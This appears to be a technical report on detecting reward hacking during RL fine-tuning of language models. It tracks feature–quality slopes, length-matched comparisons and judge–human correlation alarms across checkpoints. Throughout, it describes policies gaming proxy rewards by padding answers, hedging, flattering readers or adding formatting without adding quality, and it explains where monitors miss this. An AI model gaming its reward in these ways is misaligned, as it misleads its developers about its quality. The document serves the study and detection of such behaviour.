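# Tracking feature–quality correlations across training checkpoints to detect decoupling

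## What it means for a response feature to stop predicting quality

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its responses to prompts. A scoring function gives each response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model, called the policy, to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The number is a proxy reward, since nobody can write down a formula for everything developers want from an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts these proxies by source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and its prediction becomes the score. An AI judge can replace the human raters, or a program can check a final answer or run unit tests. RLHF normally adds a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have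 drifted from the starting model's.

A proxy for quality also measures surface features. Raters often prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher. Adding words may then be an easier way for the policy to raise its reward than adding substance. Length, headings or self-praise can correlate with quality early in a training run and stop correlating with it later.

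Detecting the change requires a series of checkpoints and a gold score in addition to the training reward. Checkpoints are saved copies of the policy from which an evaluator can sample responses. A gold score is a more trusted measure of quality, such as human labels, correct answers or a stronger independent judge. The gold score has to stay out of training because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a diagnostic that is also used as a training penalty or a stopping signal comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward.

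Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a proxy can be reasonable for some behaviour but not all. They define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, a definition that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also adopts. In their RLHF experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Training on the small model without a penalty lowered the median over five runs to 9.16, while training with the best-tuned KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the base policy, gave 16.81.

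Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what the initial correlation can guarantee. With both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is a distance between the behaviour of the new policy and that of the base. Take r = 0.5 and χ² = 1 (own calculation). The proxy must then rise by more than 0.87 standard deviations before the bound promises any improvement at all, and no policy at that distance can raise it by more than 1. A moderate correlation at the first checkpoint therefore says little about later ones, and an evaluator has to measure again as the run proceeds.

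### Three series that move separately

Each sampled response carries a feature value, a proxy reward and a gold score. From these an evaluator can plot three series across checkpoints:

- the mean level of the feature, such as average length in words;
- the feature–gold slope, the change in gold score per unit of the feature among one checkpoint's responses to the same prompt;
- the gap between the mean proxy reward and the mean gold score, after putting both on a common scale.

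From here on, decoupling means that the slope falls to zero or below while the proxy reward still favours the feature. Proxy–gold divergence means that the gap between the two scores widens because the mean proxy reward rises without a matching rise in the mean gold score. Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" for a single response and with the opposite sign, as true reward minus proxy reward, so exploitation lowers it.

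People often treat the three series as one signal. The constructed numbers below show each moving while the other two stay put.

| Checkpoint | Mean length (words) | Feature–gold slope (points per 100 words) | Mean proxy | Mean gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | 200 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Later, answers contain more | 300 | +1 | 6 | 6 |
| Later, substance no longer goes with length | 200 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
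| Later, answers flatter the reader | 200 | +1 | 7 | 5 |

In the run where answers contain more substance, mean length has grown by half and nothing is wrong, so an alarm on mean length would be false. In the run where substance no longer goes with length, short and long answers have become equally good on average, and all the means are where they started. Whether this counts as decoupling depends on the slope of the proxy reward on length, which requires no extra scoring to estimate because training has already scored the responses. If the slope is still positive, the reward still favors longer answers even though they are no longer better on average, and the means may shift later.

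In the flattering run, the policy exploits flattery rather than length, so both length series look healthy. Wang and colleagues object to feature monitoring because it gives usable diagnostics for known weaknesses but turns into "whack-a-mole" as new ones appear. KL divergence, the usual general-purpose alternative, adds up every departure from the starting model without regard to direction. The proxy–gold gap does detect the flattery, but it requires gold labels and does not identify the cause.

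### Two routes to decoupling

Suppose that for some prompt the gold score depends on length alone:

gold = 7 − ((length − 300)/100)².

Suppose 300-word answers are best and score 7 for quality, while 200-word answers leave things out and 400-word answers ramble, so both score 6. Suppose also that the proxy reward rises steadily with length, so training makes responses longer. The slope of quality against length is +2 points per 100 words when responses average 200 words, zero when they average 300, and −2 when they average 400. The quality of any given answer stays the same throughout, but training has moved the policy to lengths where adding words lowers quality.

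The slope can distinguish checkpoints that have the same mean gold score. With a spread of 50 words around each average, the mean gold score is 5.75 at 200 words, 6.75 at 300 and 5.75 again at 400 (own calculation), but the slope is +2 at 200 words and −2 at 400. The slope also reveals the change earlier, since at an average of 250 words it has already halved to +1 while mean gold is still rising. This is a small-scale version of the rise and fall of gold reward under optimization, which appears again in the rubric-trained models.

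The fitted slope equals the steepness of the curve at the mean only if lengths are distributed symmetrically. Real lengths tend to have a long right tail, so a few very long answers can trigger the alarm earlier. With a standard deviation of 50 words and a skewness of 1, the fitted slope is half a point lower at every average length and reaches zero at an average of 275 words instead of 300 (own calculation).

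Decoupling can also happen because the curve itself drops. If the policy learns to restate the question, hedge and repeat its conclusion, a 300-word answer from a late checkpoint contains less substance than one from an early checkpoint, and might score 5.5 instead of 7. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an example from a traffic simulator that uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. Among human drivers, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimized policy parks autonomous cars on the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind the blockage never arrive. The same average speed therefore goes with longer commutes than it did under human driving.

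The two routes show up in different comparisons. A feature-matched pair consists of two responses to the same prompt with about the same value of the feature, compared on gold score. Here, one response comes from an early checkpoint and the other from a late one. If the curve has dropped by 1.5 points at every length, matched pairs show a loss of 1.5, but the within-checkpoint slope doesn't reveal the drop because the curve has kept its shape. If the policy has only moved along a fixed curve, matched pairs show no difference, even if the average answer is now far too long, and the change shows up in the within-checkpoint slope instead.

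The slope mainly reveals movement along the curve, but it can also reflect a change in the curve itself, because padding usually varies from answer to answer. If all responses from a late checkpoint contain the same 200 words of substance and differ only in the amount of filler, extra length adds no quality and the slope goes to zero. In that case the curve has tilted as well as dropped, and both methods will detect the change.

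Matching also works poorly when the length distributions at two checkpoints barely overlap. If mean length goes from 200 to 400 words, with a standard deviation of 50 words at both checkpoints, only about 2% of the early responses exceed 300 words and only about 2% of the late ones fall below it (own calculation, assuming normal distributions). This leaves few pairs to compare, and the responses in them are unusual for their checkpoints. Matching works better between neighbouring checkpoints.

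The remedy depends on how the feature stopped predicting quality. A length target would bring the policy back to the peak of a fixed length–quality curve, but it would do little for answers that have lost substance at every length.

### Correlations within prompts and across them

Published work mostly reports correlations instead of slopes. Pearson's correlation between a feature x and a gold score y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

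r = cov(x, y) / (s_x s_y).

The slope divides the same covariance by the variance of x alone, so slope = r × s_y / s_x, and the slope always has the same sign as the correlation. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and has no units, while the slope is measured in points per word. Both measure only straight-line association, so in the curved example, a checkpoint centred on 300 words has a correlation of zero even though length completely determines the gold score.

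A correlation also depends on which responses are included. In a made-up example, two prompts have three responses each. The first asks for an obscure date, and its responses of 100, 150 and 200 words score 5, 4 and 3. The second asks for an explanation of photosynthesis, which the model handles well, and its responses of 400, 450 and 500 words score 9, 8 and 7. Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is −1, and the score falls by two points for every additional 100 words. Across all six responses, the correlation is +0.79, and scores appear to rise by 1.1 points per 100 words. This happens because the photosynthesis question draws answers that are both longer and better.

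This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, collect cases from psychology. In one, people who respond faster tend to be more accurate, but any one person who speeds up makes more mistakes. In a simulation they cite, 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. The rate could be higher for prompts, because they differ systematically in how long an answer they call for and how well a model can answer them. Pooling can also create a correlation that is absent within every group. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* reports a simulation with groups of ten observations and no correlation within any group. Shifting the means of just two groups produced pooled correlations from −0.56 to 0.48.

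Pooling responses across checkpoints distorts the correlation in a similar way. If answers grow longer and better as training proceeds, length and quality will be positively correlated in the pooled data even when length doesn't predict quality within any single checkpoint.

The remedy is to compare each response with others to the same prompt. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes the method for repeated measurements on people, and it also works with prompts in place of participants. The model fits a line for each prompt, with a common slope and separate intercepts, which in effect subtracts each prompt's averages before correlating. In the paper's invented data on ten participants with five measurements each, the within-person correlation is 0.96, while the correlation between the participants' averages is 0.13. Because the slope is shared, the estimate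 can be near zero if length helps on essay prompts and hurts on factual ones, which would resemble decoupling even if neither relation had changed. Bakdash and Marusich recommend plotting the data for this reason, and it is also sensible to fit separate slopes by prompt type.

Partial correlation extends the idea from prompts to any measured variable z:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

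In a constructed example, length and gold correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.60 with the number of correct facts in the answer. Holding the number of facts fixed reduces the correlation between length and gold to 0.06. This is not evidence of decoupling. Longer answers were better because they held more facts, which is how length should improve quality, and the partial correlation removes that effect. A variable the policy does not choose, such as topic, is safer to hold fixed.

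### Sampling error

An estimated correlation varies between checkpoints even when the true correlation hasn't changed, and by more than people expect. The standard way to calculate this variation uses Fisher's scale, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent responses, whatever the true correlation. With 50 responses, the standard error is 0.146, and an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.53. With 200 responses, the interval is 0.17 to 0.42 (own calculations, as are the rest in this passage).

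Comparing two checkpoints is harder because both estimates have sampling error. If each estimate uses 50 responses, a correlation that starts at 0.40 must drop to about 0.02 before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level, so a monitor with samples of this size can detect a complete loss of the correlation but very little short of that.

Several responses to one prompt are not fully independent evidence. For N prompts with k responses each, Bakdash and Marusich give N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom. Fifty prompts with four responses each therefore have 149, and the standard error on Fisher's scale is 0.082, against 0.071 if one wrongly treats the 200 responses as independent. The loss of precision is modest with four responses per prompt but severe with two, because estimating the prompt averages then uses half the data. The section on sample size covers how many labels a run needs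 in total.

### When the correlation falls and the slope does not

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike. Wang and colleagues report that reinforcing successful samples narrows the distribution of outputs, and a reward that favours a certain length can push most answers towards that length. This narrowing by itself lowers the feature–gold correlation, an effect called range restriction.

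Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the formula in the setting of personnel selection, where an employer sees job performance only for the applicants it hired. If ρ is the correlation in the full group and u is the restricted standard deviation of x divided by the full one, the restricted correlation is

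r = uρ / √(1 + (u² − 1)ρ²).

For ρ = 0.50 and u = 0.4 this comes to 0.225. In a constructed example, response lengths at the first checkpoint have a standard deviation of 100 words, gold scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the slope is +1 point per 100 words. The correlation is therefore 1/2 = 0.50, and the part of the gold score that length does not explain has a standard deviation of 1.73 points. At a later checkpoint, the standard deviation of length has fallen to 40 words. Length now contributes a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the unexplained part is still 1.73, so the standard deviation of gold scores is 1.78. The correlation falls to 0.4/1.78 = 0.225, even though an extra 100 words still goes with a gold score 1 point higher on average.

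Real data behave much as the formula predicts. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses data from students who took two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, whose scores correlate at 0.66. Among students with SAT scores above 1200, the spread of SAT scores is 51% of the original and the correlation is 0.43; the formula gives 0.41 (own calculation). Selection researchers have long warned against treating such a drop as proof that a test is useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* traces the warning to the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called the mistake a "time-honoured fallacy". A training monitor that reports only correlations can lead readers to make the same mistake, so it should also report slopes and the standard deviation of the feature at each checkpoint.

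An evaluator who knows that standard deviation can invert the formula to estimate what each checkpoint's correlation would be at the first checkpoint's spread. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give this inverse, known as Thorndike's correction, which assumes that the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it is even. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the correction when these assumptions fail, using the scores of 913 schoolchildren and selection that did not depend on x alone. The correction usually helped, but errors reached 37% even when 70% of the pupils remained in the sample. In one of the six data sets, where the curve steepened and the scatter shrank at high scores, the uncorrected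 correlation was nearly always closer to the true value.

The same assumptions limit the claim that the slope stays the same when the range changes, which holds for a straight line. On the curve that peaks at 300 words, the slope changes as soon as the mean moves, correctly reflecting a change in the value of an extra word. Noise in the gold score lowers the correlation but leaves the expected slope unchanged. According to Hunter and colleagues, random measurement error in y multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability, so a switch to graders with a reliability of 0.64 turns a correlation of 0.50 into 0.40. Error in measuring the feature flattens the slope as well. This isn't a problem for word counts, but it can be for a feature like self-praise, which a classifier has to count.

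Slopes are also hard to estimate when a feature varies little. In the worked example, where the slope is +1, 100 responses with a spread of 100 words give a standard error of about 0.17. With a spread of 40 words, the standard error is about 0.43 (own calculation), and the estimate could easily come out near zero by chance. If a policy writes nearly every answer at the same length, neither measure provides much evidence about how length relates to quality.

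## Answer length in early RLHF: comparing responses of equal length

Developers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, and mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from training was just added length. They compared responses of equal length from before and after training. With one substitution, the same method can be used to monitor checkpoints.

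They started from versions of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, that had already been trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained these models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. They trained a separate reward model on preferences from each of three datasets. In WebGPT, human raters chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, the preferences are synthetic because a language model wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to be unhelpful in one.

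### Non-length reward gain

PPO raised the mean reward on all three datasets. To find out how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues took 500 responses per model and sorted them into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one). In each bucket they subtracted the SFT model's mean reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to its share of all the responses. The result is the non-length reward gain:

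NRG = Σ w_b × (PPO mean reward in bucket b − SFT mean reward in bucket b).

If PPO had only moved responses into longer buckets and left the reward at each length unchanged, the NRG would be zero.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Reward gain | NRG | NRG as share of gain | Reward–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.72 |
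| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain disappears when responses of equal length are compared. On Stack, about half remains, possibly because the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, which left the policy little room to increase its reward by adding words. These shares are approximate. Mean rewards elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 (own calculation), which would put the Stack share nearer 70%.

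The buckets also mix responses to different prompts. A WebGPT bucket at 160 to 180 tokens contains unusually long SFT answers and unusually short PPO answers, probably to different questions. A feature-matched pair is a stricter comparison because both responses answer the same prompt.

The correlations in the table avoid this problem. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, correlated length with reward within each set of eight, and averaged the results. Length correlated much less with the preferences used to train the reward models. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. If the differences in length and quality are normally distributed, those rates correspond to correlations of about 0.18, 0.30 and 0.40 (own calculation). The comparison is rough because label noise lowers these figures and the pairs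 did not come from the SFT models. Still, it suggests that the reward models gave length too much weight before PPO began.

### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with the learned reward replaced by 1 − |length/target − 1|, which peaks when a response hits a target length. They kept the KL penalty. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each trained policy with the SFT model on 500 prompts. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. On Stack, the length-only policy won 59% and the learned-reward policy 58%; on RLCD, they won 64% and 63%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points (own calculation), so the learned reward showed no measurable advantage.

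The annotators did not judge answers by length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave a longer average, 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Training the length-only policy without the KL penalty raised its average length to 167 tokens and lowered its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy lengthens its answers by being more descriptive. If so, rewarding length alone also improved the answers in other ways.

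A more basic limit of the bucket analysis is that it measures only the proxy reward. An NRG of 2% shows that PPO hardly raised the reward at a given length, but not whether human raters would have found the longer answers better or worse. The study measured quality only with simulated annotators, which Singhal and colleagues warned might themselves favour length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the study as a case where an apparent quality gain was mostly a length gain. The buckets support that claim for reward on two of the three datasets, but for quality it depends on the simulated annotators.

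Recent measurements of AI judges justify the warning. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, when human annotators rated a pair as a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses much more than humans did, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them slightly less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher for the same question and judge. Some of that difference may reflect real quality, since longer answers can contain more.

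### Replacing reward with gold score

To turn the method into a checkpoint monitor, an evaluator can put gold scores in the buckets in place of rewards and compare an early checkpoint with a later one. The change in mean gold score then splits exactly into two parts. Let p and q be a bucket's share of the early and late responses, and let E and L be its mean gold score early and late. Then

change in mean gold = Σ ½(p + q)(L − E) + Σ ½(E + L)(q − p).

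The sum with (L − E) measures the change in quality at a given length. If both checkpoints have the same number of responses, this sum uses the same weights as the NRG. The sum with (q − p) measures the effect of moving responses between lengths. The numbers below are made up, and the results from them are this report's own calculations.

| Length (words) | Early share | Late share | Early gold | Late gold |
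|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 200–300 | 40% | 40% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 300–400 | 10% | 50% | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Mean gold goes from 5.55 to 5.40, a change of −0.15. The within-bucket part is

0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−1.0) = −0.65,

and the shift between buckets contributes

4.75 × (−0.4) + 5.75 × 0 + 6.0 × 0.4 = +0.50.

Answers have become clearly worse at every length, but the shift to longer answers has hidden most of the loss. Both routes to decoupling occurred, since the curve dropped while the policy moved along it. The late scores also level off between the middle and top length buckets, so making answers even longer would no longer raise quality.

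Suppose each checkpoint has 200 independent responses and gold scores vary within a bucket with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The change in mean gold then has a standard error of 0.16, so a change of −0.15 would not trigger any sensible alarm. The within-bucket part of the change has a standard error of 0.18, so its value of −0.65 is more than three standard errors below zero.

The split depends somewhat on the weights. The within-bucket part is −0.55 using only the early shares and −0.75 using only the late shares. An evaluator should choose the weights before the run starts, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever version looks better.

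Bucketing also limits the effect of a length-biased judge. Both responses in a bucket have about the same length, so a bonus for length mostly cancels in the within-bucket part, but the shift between buckets includes the full bonus. If the judge added 0.59 points per doubling for length alone, moving 40% of responses from about 150 to about 350 words would add 0.29 points, more than half of the +0.50 in the example. A biased judge can also keep the feature–gold slope positive after extra words have stopped adding real value.

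The effect of length cancels only if the buckets are narrow. If late responses in a 100-word bucket average 20 words longer than early ones, and the slope is +1 point per 100 words, the measured difference within the bucket is 0.2 points too high. Comparing only pairs of responses with similar lengths avoids fixed buckets. *SERL* (2025), a method in which a model judges its own responses during training, counts a comparison only if the ratio of the two lengths is within a set distance of 1. An evaluator could apply the same rule to pairs of responses to the same prompt from two checkpoints.

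LLM judges can also be less accurate on long responses. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length and measured how often four strong judges were right in each. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of six datasets. Where that happens, judge scores would tend to understate real differences in the longest buckets. Human labels are therefore most useful in those buckets, which fill up as a run proceeds.

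### When early and late lengths do not overlap

In the example, every bucket held responses from both checkpoints, but Singhal and colleagues found little overlap between SFT and PPO lengths on WebGPT and Stack. A bucket with responses from only one model can't contribute to the average difference, so the 2% figure for WebGPT comes from a minority of unusual responses. A monitor should therefore report the share of responses in buckets that include both checkpoints. If that share is small, the within-bucket result is weak evidence about the typical late response.

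The easiest remedy is to sample more responses per prompt, since counting words takes almost no compute and only the matched responses need gold labels. In the earlier example, the checkpoints average 200 and 400 words. With eight early samples per prompt, about 17% of prompts have at least one early response above 300 words, and with 64 samples about 77% do (own calculation, assuming independent normal lengths). Eight samples would not have been enough on WebGPT, where the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and PPO responses averaged 230. On Stack and RLCD, the longest of eight came close to the PPO average or exceeded it. Selecting the early checkpoint's longest responses may also bias the comparison. The longest of 64 may be long because it rambles, which would make the late checkpoint look better than it is.

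Singhal and colleagues instead did a second PPO run with the KL penalty three times as strong. On WebGPT this kept the mean length at 120 tokens, and the NRG was 15% of the reward gain. But the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20, so the 15% figure comes from a policy that had barely exploited the reward. On Stack the stronger penalty reduced the mean length only from 257 to 250 tokens, which did little to increase overlap. A less drastic approach is to match neighbouring checkpoints and add up the within-bucket changes, but this requires labelling every checkpoint along the way, and their sampling errors accumulate.

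Researchers can also generate comparison answers at the required length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. They had GPT-4 write references in five length ranges, from 0–200 up to 800–1,000 words, and compared each test answer with the reference in the same range. They then measured the effect of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, on three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model. DPO made the answers longer at all three sizes.

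| Model size (parameters) | Win-rate gain, ordinary references (points) | Win-rate gain, length-matched references (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13 billion | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 billion | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after length matching (own calculation), far more than on WebGPT, though these figures measure judge preferences and the WebGPT figure measures the training reward. The method assumes that GPT-4 writes equally well at any requested length, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation. A monitor that prompted an early checkpoint for 400-word answers would need the same assumption, which would be harder to defend for a small model.

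A looser form of matching compares whole policies that have the same mean length. This removes the difference in mean length, but the two policies can still write answers of very different lengths to the same prompt. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks this comparison, and says that only a length-matched or longer-trained baseline could separate the effect of its method from that of length. The accuracy gain from the method was larger in runs where answers had grown more, with a correlation of 0.65 over five runs of one model and 0.92 over three runs of another. Neither correlation is significant, and with three runs the standard error on Fisher's scale, 1/√(n − 3), is undefined.

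### Length-controlled win rates

Regression can adjust for length without any matched responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's preferences with

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The instruction term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is especially strong or weak. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra word counts for more than the thousandth. After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities. This average estimates how often the model being evaluated would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. When comparing checkpoints, the first one can serve as the baseline.

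The adjustment made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be detailed instead of concise raised its ordinary win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjusted rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference.

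The drawback is extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. All the short answers lost and most of the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted wins for full-length answers that did not exist. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. Simple matching, which averages the win rate separately over answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, did worse here. It raised the manipulated score by 40.8 points because one group held too few answers for a stable estimate.

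A checkpoint monitor can make the same error without any manipulation. For example, on the length–quality curve that peaks at 300 words, suppose early responses average 200 words and late ones 400. A straight line fitted to the early responses rises by 2 points per 100 words and predicts a gold score of 9.75 at 400 words, but the late responses average 5.75. The regression would show a loss of 4 points at equal length, even though the quality of a 400-word answer has not changed (own calculation). A curve that flattens, such as tanh, would shrink the error, but its shape is still a guess about lengths that the early checkpoint never produced.

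Hu and colleagues compared the adjusted rates with human votes on three sets of GPT-4 answers and found gaps of 24, 7 and 17 points. These gaps overstate the error in the adjusted rates, which estimate preferences between answers of equal length, because the people voting compared answers of unequal length. Their human votes on length-matched pairs are a fairer standard. The adjusted rates differ from those votes by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points (own calculation), while the judge's win rates on the matched pairs are within about 1 point of them.

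Researchers nevertheless rely on the adjustment where lengths differ widely. *GIFT* (2025) uses it to compare a policy that averages 4,291 tokens with one that averages 2,203, and reports adjusted win rates of 48.77% and 35.33%. The longer policy may well be better, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the regression because its responses are about twice as long. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a similar regression, with a term for relative response length, and checks the results with direct pairwise comparisons and a second AI judge. Its method for controlling length during training beats two competing methods in all of these checks.

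### Frozen and refitted rewards

Length growth is still common with newer models and algorithms. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses can lengthen rapidly during RLHF, and describes countering this with a bonus for the shorter responses in each prompt's group. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training with GRPO doubled the mean length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A length-aware version raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the mean length almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require longer answers.

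Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared length exploitation under two versions of one reward. The reward comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's responses from expert demonstrations, which GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or for children. The classifier uses eight features: length, five topic proportions, and an AI judge's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The more a response resembles a demonstration on these features, the more reward it earns. The frozen version keeps the classifier fixed after its initial fit, while the online version repeatedly refits it to recent responses. The policy in both runs was Qwen2.5-3B after SFT on the same demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens.

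| Measure | Frozen reward | Online reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first and last 50 of 1,250 steps (tokens) | 574 → 1,480 | 553 → 648 |
| Distance from demonstration lengths, adult / child (tokens) | 948 / 987 | 174 / 133 |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores a response, adult / child | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

We converted the distances from the paper's normalized units. They measure how much response lengths would have to change, on average, to match those of the demonstrations.

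The frozen classifier had positive coefficients on length and length squared. For adults, these terms add about 2.4 to the log-odds when length increases from 574 to 1,480 tokens, excluding interactions with other features (own calculation). By the end of the run, the reward was higher for the policy's responses than for the expert demonstrations more than 90% of the time. Evaluators can calculate this percentage without gold labels, so it is an easy warning sign to check for any reward that comes with a set of trusted answers.

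Quality fell at the same time. The SFT model won 79.0% of its comparisons with the original model before this training, but 58.1% after training on the frozen reward. The online policy beat the frozen one in 84.2% of direct comparisons (95% interval 81.0 to 87.0). A single AI judge made these comparisons, but a bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because it would have helped the frozen policy. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and online versions won 83.7% and 84.6% of their comparisons, which suggests that length caused the failure.

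The failure did not occur in runs that started from the original model without SFT. In those runs, response lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations under both rewards, and the online policy's 53.4% win rate over the frozen one is compatible with no difference. The intervals leave out variation between training runs, so the results do not establish how often a frozen reward leads to runaway length. The judge did not compare responses of equal length, so the drop to 58.1% could have occurred because answers were too long, because they had become worse at every length, or both.

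## Judge–human correlation over ten checkpoints of fine-tuning

Most of the length studies compared models before and after training. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, followed language models through ten checkpoints, using an AI judge's scores as the proxy reward and human ratings collected along the way as the gold score. The correlation between the two within a checkpoint measures how closely the judge's scores still track human ratings.

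Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 models on four tasks (summarization, instruction following, refusing unsafe requests, and long answers with citations). They trained each model with DPO or RLHF against a fixed judge, either GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B, for 32 conditions in total. Three people rated each of 1,200 response pairs, 300 per task. The raters agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 to 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Akter and colleagues call a response "gaming" if it earns a high judge score through features like bullet points, padding or hedging rather than quality. Overall, 17.1% of responses were gaming.

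### The correlation alarm

During a calibration phase, the detector records how much the judge–human correlation normally changes. It then raises an alarm when the drop in correlation, Δρ, exceeds the calibration mean by more than two standard deviations:

Δρ > μ + 2σ.

For summarization models trained with DPO, Akter and colleagues report these results:

| Judge | Correlation at checkpoint 1 | Correlation at checkpoint 10 | Alarm | Drop at alarm |
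|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.61 | Checkpoint 4 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.79 | 0.58 | Checkpoint 3 | 0.12 |

A decline counts as visible to people once the human win rate drops below 50%. Across conditions, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before that point, with an interquartile range of two to four. In a run with ten checkpoints, that would leave time to intervene.

However, the lead depends on a lenient definition of decline. A fall in win rate from 75% to 55% would be a serious loss of quality but wouldn't count. In the paper's mitigation experiment, the untreated baseline has a correlation of 0.61, the same as the GPT-4 run at checkpoint 10, and a win rate of 52.1%, which this definition also wouldn't count as a decline.

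Akter and colleagues also describe the monitor as needing no human labels after calibration. But calculating the judge–human correlation for a new checkpoint requires human scores from that checkpoint, and people rated responses throughout the experiment. An evaluator could also use those scores to track the mean human score and set a statistical threshold for it. That would be a fairer baseline for the correlation alarm than waiting for the win rate to cross 50%.

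### Calibration, window and sample size

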